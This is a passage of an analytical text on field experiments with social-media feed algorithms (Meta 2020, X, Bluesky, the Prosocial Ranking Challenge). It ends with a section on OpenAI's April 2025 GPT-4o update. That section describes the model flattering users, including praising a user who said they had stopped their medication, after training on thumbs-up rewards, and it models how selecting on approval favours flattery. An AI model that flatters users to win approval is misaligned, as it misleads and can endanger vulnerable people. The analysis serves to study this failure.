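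People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. Kelly reports in *Chronological feeds won’t fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests* that they saw 15.2 percent more political content and 68.8 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other. In a companion experiment, Facebook users spent three months without reshared posts. Their polarization didn't change either, but they knew less about the news.

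The chronological group saw a different mix of posts but probably also read fewer of them. If the share of untrustworthy content in someone's feed rises by 68.8 percent but they read 41 percent fewer posts, they see about as much of it as before. The political scientist Kevin Munger notes in *seeing like a newsfeed* that some participants cut their use sharply or left the platform, so the experiment was closer to a test of quitting for them. He also points out that a few accounts that post constantly can fill a chronological feed and push down a friend's baby announcement.

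Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the findings added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reports that Talia Jomini Stroud, who led the project's academic team with Joshua Tucker, said this was "not the statement we would make". She and Tucker concluded only that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change people's attitudes. They said they didn't know why. The studies may have been too short, or television and newspapers may matter more.

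### The 63 emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta altered the comparison group's feed with 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to limit the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the published study didn't mention these changes. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the protection may have come from the emergency version.

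Bagchi and colleagues used Facebook's records of how often people saw links to more than a thousand news sources. In the months after election day, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24 percent lower than before.

By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain only part of the difference between the two feeds. If the chronological feed had 68.8 percent more untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed had about 41 percent less than the chronological one, a ratio of 0.59. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop and affected only the algorithmic feed. The drop began on 3 November and covered the last 51 of the study's 91 days, so with the ordinary ranking the algorithmic feed would have had about 32 percent less. If the changes had been in force for all 91 days, the ratio with the ordinary ranking would have been 0.59/0.76 = 0.78,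 or 22 percent less.

On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have. But this estimate is shaky because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the 24 percent comes from comparing periods rather than randomly assigned groups. The measured drop would be too large if misinformation surged before the election, or too small if it surged afterwards. The chronological feeds may have changed too, because people who see less misinformation have less of it to share. Meta has not disclosed when most of the changes took effect or what each one did.

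Bagchi and colleagues also argue that changing the comparison feed during the experiment affects the study's validity. The comparison is still sound. Both groups went through the same weeks, so random assignment gives a fair estimate of what the chronological feed did relative to the ranking Meta was using at the time. The original paper warned that the results might differ with another ranking system, but readers couldn't learn from that general warning that the ranking changed partway through the study, or that the change probably affected one of the main outcomes. Bagchi and colleagues make a good case that the figure for untrustworthy content doesn't represent Facebook's algorithm in ordinary times, but they don't show that it was wrong for the autumn of 2020.

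It is harder to say what the changes mean for the result on polarization, because Bagchi and colleagues have no data on attitudes. The emergency ranking probably made the two feeds differ more in misinformation than they usually would. If misinformation made the chronological group more hostile to the other party while posts from moderate friends made it less hostile, the two effects could have cancelled out, though they might not have under the ordinary ranking.

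### Turning the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that didn't need the company's cooperation, because users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose their own feed. The "Following" tab was chronological, while the "For you" tab used an algorithm to select and order posts, including posts from accounts the user didn't follow. In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent the chronological one.

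The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore had to switch feeds, while others kept the one they had. About 85 percent said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The table gives percentages for the four resulting groups at the end of the study.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm, then chronological |
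|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Average share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one gave more conservative answers than those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who were switched the other way answered much like those who kept the algorithmic feed.

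Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would take someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 in the same direction, which is not significant. The published figures imply an interval from about −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a 0.12 shift back in the liberal direction.

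Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification. The shift in attitudes seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. Some participants installed a browser extension, which showed how the algorithm changed their feeds. Conservative posts made up a larger share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one (17.1 percent versus 14.6), as did posts from political activists (27.3 percent versus 21.5). Posts from news organizations made up a smaller share (11.3 percent versus 26.7).

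### Why turning it off might change nothing

Let Y(past, present) stand for a person's political attitudes, given the feed they had before the study and the one they have during it, with A for algorithmic and C for chronological. The two effects are:

Effect of turning on = Y(C, A) − Y(C, C)

Effect of turning off = Y(A, C) − Y(A, A)

The algorithm's effect on its long-term users is Y(A, A) − Y(C, C). Suppose Y(C, C) is 0 and the other three values are 0.12. Turning the algorithm off would then have no effect, even though the algorithm has shifted its users by 0.12. Turning it off would also have no effect if it had never influenced anyone. The 2020 experiment measured only the effect of turning it off, so its null result fits both cases.

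Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's effects could persist because people follow some of the unfamiliar accounts it shows them, and those accounts still appear after a switch to the chronological feed. Among the 2,387 participants whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could examine, turning the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative activists. Turning it off had no significant effect on whom they followed. The browser extension recorded both tabs, so the researchers could also compare participants' chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the study on the algorithmic feed than in those of people who had kept the chronological one.

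The same thing could have happened on Facebook, where chronological feeds still drew on the friends, pages and groups that people had built up over the years. In a letter to *Science*, Solomon Messing raises the possibility that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups polarize people's networks. Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook for a time reduced political polarization. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, but it also removes everything else on Facebook, so the comparison is only suggestive.

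The new follows probably can't explain the whole shift in attitudes. Getting the algorithm raised the share of people following a conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points. If those people alone had produced the average shift of 0.12 standard deviations, they would have had to move by more than 3 standard deviations on average. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added others, but much of the shift may have come directly from posts in the algorithmic feed. People may also have kept the opinions they had formed, regardless of whom they followed.

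Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to "initial exposure" to the algorithm, which is also a little too strong. Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, and in 2023 users had to actively choose the chronological feed, so many people in the chronological group had probably seen the algorithmic feed before. If its effects last for years, some of these people should already have had them. They may have avoided the algorithm since the company changed hands in 2022, or the shift may have depended on the news that summer.

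### Different feeds or different people?

The rival explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to the algorithm. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because it determined only which feed people got during the study. Everyone who was switched to the algorithm had earlier chosen the chronological feed.

The chronological users were somewhat older (51.6 years on average, compared with 50.1), more often white and more often college-educated. They also used X more and were more likely to read hard news there. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics and got similar results. They also used these characteristics to predict each person's chance of having the chronological feed. The effects did not differ significantly between people with a high predicted chance and those with a low one, although they did differ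 between people who actually had the chronological feed and those who had the algorithmic one.

These checks are limited by the characteristics used to make the predictions. The groups differ so little in age, race and education that the predictions can't separate them well, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence. People's wish for control over what they see could influence both which feed they choose and how they react to losing that control, but the researchers had no measure of it.

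For most people, the first feed may reflect only the default rather than a preference. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a poll from September 2026, 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38 percent preferred chronological feeds and 44 percent algorithmic ones. If preferences on X in 2023 were similar, many of the 76 percent on the algorithmic feed would have preferred the chronological one. The two groups would then differ less in their tastes, though they may still differ in how readily they change a setting.

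The results in the table slightly support persistence. If most of the effect appears within seven weeks, only the group without recent exposure to the algorithm should stand out, and on the three political questions it does. People who had just gained the algorithm ended up close to its long-term users. Selection could produce the same numbers, but only if the chronological users started out less conservative and then happened to shift by about enough to match the long-term users.

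To decide the matter, the researchers could add a phase that returns a random half of the people who had gained the algorithm to the chronological feed for seven more weeks. All these people would have made the same initial choice, so differences in personality could not explain the result. If the half without the algorithm kept its new attitudes, the effect would be persistent. Google's ad experiments ended with a similar phase. The researchers could also test the role of followed accounts by hiding the newly followed ones from some of the people returned to the chronological feed.

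### One person's feed and everyone's

Facebook and Instagram together had about 231 million American users in 2020, and the whole sample was about one in 5,000 of them. When a participant got a chronological feed, their friends and the pages they followed still had reason to write posts that would do well in the algorithmic feed. The experiment therefore compared two ways of sorting posts from an algorithmic platform. If everyone's feed became chronological, people might post different things.

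Clementson (2026) describes how this happens in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. Ranking rewards certain messages, and people who post learn which ones spread. This changes the supply of messages for everyone, including people who never see a ranked feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same reservation about the 2020 results. That paper found that, compared with posts from a chronological feed, posts selected by Twitter's algorithm left readers with a better opinion of their own political side and a worse opinion of the other. These were reactions to individual posts, which may not add up to a lasting change in attitudes.

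Changing everyone's feed could improve or worsen what users see. Without a ranking that rewards outrage, users might write fewer angry posts. But a chronological feed rewards accounts that post constantly, and more accounts would have reason to post that way if every user had one. As with job counselling, comparing individuals can't show what the overall effect would be. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person and are a poor way to study polarization in a whole society. That argument is too broad if it includes trials that randomize whole communities, as the French experiment did with labour markets. However, politics is harder to divide into separate areas because a post can reach the entire country.

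### Results that expire

Even a perfect experiment on everyone's feed would describe the platform only as it was during the experiment. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that one-off experiments on social media lose value quickly because the platforms keep changing. In the summer of 2021, a few months after the election study ended, Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed to compete with TikTok. The results, published in 2023, described a version of Instagram that no longer existed, so nobody could repeat the experiment on it.

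Munger's *Knowledge Decays* treats this as a problem of temporal validity, the part of external validity that concerns time. Applying a result to a new setting requires some knowledge of that setting. A prediction applies a result to the future, which nobody can know, so no statistical method can guarantee that the result will still hold. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2024), Munger concludes that governments should regulate platforms in advance, since even the companies don't understand the platforms' effects.

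X offers a recent example of how fast a feed can change. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study of 715 American users whose algorithmic feeds favoured posts that conflicted with their values. According to X's former head of product, the company changed the algorithm after the results appeared and cut such "rage bait" by a factor of about ten. If he is right, the findings no longer describe X's feed, partly because they were published.

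The effect of switching feeds can vary over time even when the platform's rules stay the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed in many different months. The switch increased engagement in about a third of them, whereas both field experiments suggest that chronological feeds reduce it. The simulation treats the accounts people retweeted in the previous month as the ones they follow, so it may misjudge what they would see. Still, a seven-week experiment could not reveal such variation.

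Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, reply that Munger asks for too much. All causal estimates depend on assumptions, even estimates from randomized experiments, which depend, for example, on there being no spillovers. Assuming that something will stay the same over time is another assumption of this kind, and sometimes a reasonable one. Many changes are adaptations that researchers can study, such as creators adjusting their posts to a new ranking. An estimate that soon becomes outdated can still reveal a mechanism that lasts.

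The 0.12 figure from the X experiment comes from American users in the summer of 2023, and even its sign may not hold in other settings. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that an algorithm built to increase engagement could favour other political views in countries where different content gets the most attention. But the idea that people keep following accounts an algorithm has shown them doesn't depend on the politics of those accounts, so researchers could test it on any platform that recommends accounts to follow.

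Some features of a feed algorithm change more slowly than others. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. This tendency outlasted the change of owner and several years of updates. When that research appeared in 2022, a reader could have assumed that the tendency would continue and been right a year later, though without any guarantee. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* tries to make such judgements more precise by calculating how much an estimate's uncertainty grows with time under stricter or looser assumptions, but the answer still depends on which assumptions one accepts.

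The more practical response is to repeat the measurements. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out that platforms rarely cooperate with outside experimenters, so studies like the 2020 one are hard to repeat. Researchers don't need that cooperation when users can choose their own feed, as on X, or when a browser extension can reorder it. Automated accounts can track the content of feeds even more cheaply. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), AI agents split their time evenly between X's two tabs and compare what appears in each, although what an agent clicks on in one tab may affect what it sees in the other. Repeated audits could show when an algorithm has changed enough to require a new experiment on people.

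## Re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility: ten days, eight weeks and six months

Researchers can change what people see on X without the platform's cooperation by using a browser extension, a small program that users add to their web browser. When someone opens X on a computer, the browser requests posts from the platform's servers. The extension intercepts the reply and sends the posts to the researchers' own server, which selects and orders what to display. This lets researchers move posts down, remove them or add new ones, but it doesn't work in X's phone app. On Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, researchers don't need an extension, because anyone can build a feed and users can subscribe to it.

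Three teams used these tools around the 2024 US presidential election. Earlier experiments had switched people to chronological feeds and found no change in affective polarization, but a chronological feed isn't designed to remove hostile posts. The new experiments targeted hostility directly and lasted from a week to several months.

### One week on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post in their feeds for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. About a tenth of the posts people saw met this standard.

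For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, everyone kept their usual feed. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People shown fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people shown more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

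The two effects are about the same size, although the first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent and the second raised it by only 23 percent. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the second effect would have been about 0.5 degrees. The margins of error are wide enough to include an effect that small, but the added posts may also have influenced readers unusually strongly because they supported the reader's own side.

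In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts reported feeling less angry and less sad. These differences were not significant in the survey after the experiment, which covered emotions over the whole week. Neither treatment significantly changed how often people used X or how much they posted and shared. Piccardi and colleagues didn't test whether the warmer feelings lasted.

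### Eight weeks on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds. The first was chronological. The second ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them, as large platforms do. The third, called "diversified extremity", moved down toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly, and was meant to favour constructive posts.

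The engagement-based feed showed much more political content and moral outrage than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports increases of up to roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3 percent increase in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80 percent probably refers to outrage.

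The diversified feed showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one. This difference results partly from the feed's design, as a referee objected in the published peer reviews of the Bluesky study. The referee was more surprised that the diversified feed also showed less constructive content, the opposite of what the researchers intended.

Compared with the chronological group, people with the engagement-based feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party. But they also rated toxic posts 4 to 5 points less appropriate on a 100-point scale, and thought other users would disapprove of them more. Brady suggests that people saw toxic posts start fights and inferred that the community objected to them.

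The diversified feed moved these ratings in the other direction. People who saw fewer toxic posts considered such posts 3 to 4 points more appropriate than the engagement-based group did. Brady's team counts this change in perceived norms as more accurate, because people with the engagement-based feed had underestimated how much others tolerated toxic posts. A platform that wanted its users to disapprove of toxic posts might not consider the change an improvement.

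Compared with the engagement-based feed, the diversified feed didn't significantly change people's estimates of how much of Bluesky's content was political, partisan, emotional or toxic. The engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what people posted, liked or shared.

After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one. This result is tentative because enjoyment was an exploratory outcome and the original plan didn't include separate analyses of the periods before and after the election. Participants also had to log in twice a day and interact with posts at least three times a week, so the study can't show whether people would use Bluesky less if they were free to.

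The Bluesky study cannot fill the gap between the other two experiments either. Referees had warned that about 530 people per group would be too few to detect a change in feelings towards the other party, so the researchers made those feelings an exploratory outcome and focused on what people believed about others.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking algorithms between September 2024 and February 2025. They chose three from a competition they held for new algorithms and added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people who used at least one of these sites on a computer. The table gives each algorithm's effect compared with a control group that kept the usual rankings. The polarization index combines feelings towards each party with how comfortable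 people are having friends from it.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Polarization index, standard deviations | Time on X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36 |
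| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | +0.19 |

Only the reductions of 0.042 and 0.044 are statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to establish that any algorithm was better than another. The researchers had planned to average the results across all five algorithms, and this average shows a statistically significant fall of 0.027 standard deviations in the index. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, but this is significant only at the 10 percent level.

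Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree reduction with an average rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in American polarization, and conclude that the algorithms reversed about two and a half years of that rise. But the average gap in the study was about 40 degrees, so the algorithms closed less than 4 percent of it.

Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, from an average of about 3 minutes. It fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. General trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news, support for political violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it.

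Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. A survey just before the election received 5,700 responses, and the final survey in January received 3,739. Nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after they joined, so the early departures can't have been a reaction to the new rankings, but they do make the sample less representative.

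Only about 53 percent of the 9,386 people answered a survey after treatment began. The analysis compares each person's answers before and after, so the result on polarization is based on about 5,000 people. People in the treated and control groups completed surveys at almost the same rate, which makes it less likely that later departures biased the comparison.

### Did the short experiment predict the long one?

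Stray and colleagues note that their 1.5-degree effect is similar to the earlier 2.1-degree effect, and suggest that this kind of research may be producing replicable results. Both effects are in the same direction, but the experiments differed in other ways besides length.

| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | X | Facebook, X and Reddit |
| Participants | Partisans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political | Users of any of the three platforms |
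| Average use on a computer | 44 minutes a day | About 8.5 minutes a day |
| Time since the feed changed | One week | Mostly one to four months |
| Outcome | Warmth towards the other party | Gap between warmth towards own and other party |
| Effect in degrees | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −3.0 to +0.1 |

The outcomes in the table differ, and the gap can shrink either because people like the other party more or because they like their own less. In the longer experiment, these two changes contributed about equally to the polarization index, although neither was significant on its own. If they also contributed about equally to the 1.5 degrees, people warmed to the other party by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in the week-long experiment.

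The effect didn't necessarily fade. People in the longer experiment spent about a fifth as much time on feeds the researchers could change, and most of the algorithms did less to remove hostile posts. A weaker treatment whose effect builds up over months could produce the same 0.7 degrees as a stronger one whose effect wears off.

The effect may also depend on the platform. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the reduction in the index shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 and was no longer significant. This is consistent with re-ranking working mainly on X, where the short experiment took place, but the smaller reduction could also be due to chance.

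Even if the outcomes and treatments had been identical, the estimates would be too imprecise for a useful comparison. The difference between 2.1 and 1.5 degrees has a margin of error of about 2.5 degrees. A company could reasonably have used the week-long result to predict that a longer treatment would reduce hostility a little, but it couldn't use these data to work out how to convert a one-week effect into a six-month one.

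### Had the effect settled?

Stray and colleagues argue that their experiment "likely captured equilibrium effects" because users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm and the experiment lasted longer. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post on the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that six months should be enough for any novelty to wear off.

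But no participant had been treated for six months when they answered the last survey. The two bridging algorithms started on 6 September, about four months before that survey. The other three started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. When participants answered the pre-election survey, these three had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit and one to two weeks on Facebook.

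The published estimate pools both surveys, and about 60 percent of the responses came from the earlier, pre-election survey. If the effect of the three later algorithms builds up with a half-life of 30 days, roughly what industry experts reported for the effects of ranking changes on activity, it would have reached 46 percent of its final size by the pre-election survey and 91 percent by the final one. The pooled estimate would then be about 64 percent of the final effect, assuming each response counts equally. If the effect faded over time, the pooled estimate would overstate the final effect.

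The three-month rule comes from industry experience with how users adjust to a change, and it may not apply to feelings about political parties. It doesn't hold for every product, since Pandora's listeners took more than a year to finish responding to extra ads.

Stray and colleagues could report separate estimates for the two surveys. Similar effects in both would support their claim, though the margins of error would be wide. The election took place between the surveys, so any difference could be due to politics rather than longer exposure. The researchers could have separated these explanations by starting the same algorithm in September for some randomly chosen people and in December for others, then comparing the two groups, as Google did with long-treated and newly treated users. The actual start dates varied by algorithm and by when people joined, so they don't allow this comparison.

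Even a stable effect would show only that the participants had adjusted. An equilibrium effect also includes the responses of creators and other users, and creators had no reason to respond to an experiment that changed the feeds of about 7,000 people across three huge platforms.

### Would the effect be larger if a platform adopted the ranking?

The researchers expect that it would, because a platform could change the feeds on people's phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and creators would adapt to the new ranking. They acknowledge that their experiment can't measure the effects of re-ranking everyone's feed.

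Participants could do up to 70 percent of their social media use on other devices, such as phones, where they still saw the usual feeds. Re-ranking those feeds too would mean they saw more re-ranked content, even if other users didn't react to the change. The effect would probably be larger, but not necessarily in proportion, since the week-long experiment found similar effects from very different changes in exposure.

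The argument about sharing can be written as a simple model. Suppose the new ranking directly reduces each person's hostility by d, and each one-degree fall among the people they follow reduces it by a further r. With everyone treated, and r below 1, the total reduction is

d + rd + r²d + … = d/(1 − r)

If d is 1.5 degrees, the total is about 1.9 degrees when r is 0.2 and 3 degrees when r is 0.5. An experiment on a few thousand scattered users measures only d.

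For r to be positive, people whose feeds become less hostile must post or share less hostile material. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research that supports this. However, the week-long X experiment found no significant change in how much people posted or shared, and the Bluesky experiment found no significant change in behaviour even though people's feeds differed greatly. Small changes could have gone undetected. The Challenge's researchers can test this step directly because they collected 1.2 million posts and comments written by participants, but they haven't yet analysed the text.

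Creators would have a strong reason to respond if everyone's feed changed. Politicians and journalists might write more constructively to reach more people, as the researchers hope. They might also learn to write whatever the scoring software rates highly. The team had planned to reward comments for nuance, but dropped that score after finding that it mostly measured length. If a platform had adopted it, people could have gained attention by writing longer comments. Add News would instead give news outlets a strong incentive to get onto its list of 95.

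Creators' responses could therefore increase the effect, cancel it or reverse it. To find out, researchers would need to change the ranking for some whole communities and leave others as they are, much as the French counselling experiment did with labour markets. Subreddits are partly separate communities, so Reddit could randomly choose some of them, re-rank the comments for every reader, and a year later compare what people write there with what they write in the others. Some members of the project are now building feeds that any Bluesky user can choose. These could show whether people keep using them, but those who choose them will differ from those who don't, and creators will have little reason to adapt unless many people switch.

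## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a good A/B test followed by a rollback

The feed re-ranking experiments could not show what would happen if a platform adopted their algorithms for everyone. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, did go from a small A/B test to a full release. Users in the test liked the new version, but four days after the release began, OpenAI started to withdraw it because it was sycophantic.

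OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers first train a model on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Engineers usually test many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model.

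The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's usual checks of the combined model, automated evaluations of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The A/B test tracked ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns, and the small number of users who got the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation. The company decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

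The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise and more troubling replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

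OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### What only The New York Times reported

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times in November 2025, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, engineers had created many candidate versions and picked a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI's own accounts don't mention the return rates.

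The newspaper also reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. If the employees are right, some staff had already identified the problem, and the company's main mistake was to overrule them.

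Neither side has published the test's size, its length, or HH's winning margin. Georgetown Law's open questions also include what the release thresholds were and who approved the launch.

### Three separate failures

The test did not measure sycophancy. A thumbs-up, a preference for one answer over another and a return visit can all mean that an answer was useful, or that it was flattering. Adding more users would have made the averages more precise without separating the two explanations. A direct check could have taken little effort, such as asking the model to judge the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

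The test also measured approval at the moment of use. Someone who asks whether to quit a job rates the answer before knowing how the decision turns out. Measuring over a longer period helps only if the measure captures those consequences. The daily return rate covers more than one conversation, but it also favoured HH. The next section covers experiments on what sycophancy does to users, which have to measure something other than whether people liked the answer.

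Finally, OpenAI combined changes that had each looked good alone. It thinks that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose this signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one. Thumbs-up data add 0.5 points to the flattering answer, and memory and newer data add 0.3 points each. The honest answer stays ahead with any one or two of these changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,024.

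The combination can explain why separate tests missed the problem, but not why the last A/B test did, because OpenAI ran that test on the combined model. The combination also may not have been the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to one factor, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these possible causes.

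Users liked HH in the test, and the newspaper says only that the most vocal users hated it after release. The average user may still have given it more thumbs-up than its predecessor, in which case the test predicted approval correctly. Approval could also have dropped because everyone now had the same model. A test user who is told that their idea is brilliant has little reason to doubt it. After the release, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT praised everyone. If OpenAI published the ratings from those four days, readers could check whether approval fell.

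### Choosing the best of a hundred versions

A company that releases whichever version scores highest is selecting on a proxy, a measure that stands in for what it wants. Suppose a team makes 100 versions of a chatbot. Each version's measured score M is the sum of its true value V and an error E:

M = V + E

V and E are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. M therefore has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 3.5. Since V and E vary equally, on average only half of that score, about 1.8 points, is true value.

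If the error is random noise, the main result is that the winner would score lower on a second test. It would score about 1.8, but it would still be much better than the average version.

Flattery is a different kind of error because people who enjoyed it in the first test will probably enjoy it in the second, so the winner would score about 3.5 again. Flattery can also do harm. If it raises a version's score by F points, and each of those points later does users c points of harm, the version's net value is V − cF. The table gives the winner's average result relative to an average version.

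| Number of versions | Measured score | True value before harm | Net value if c = 0.5 | Net value if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | +1.4 | −2.7 |

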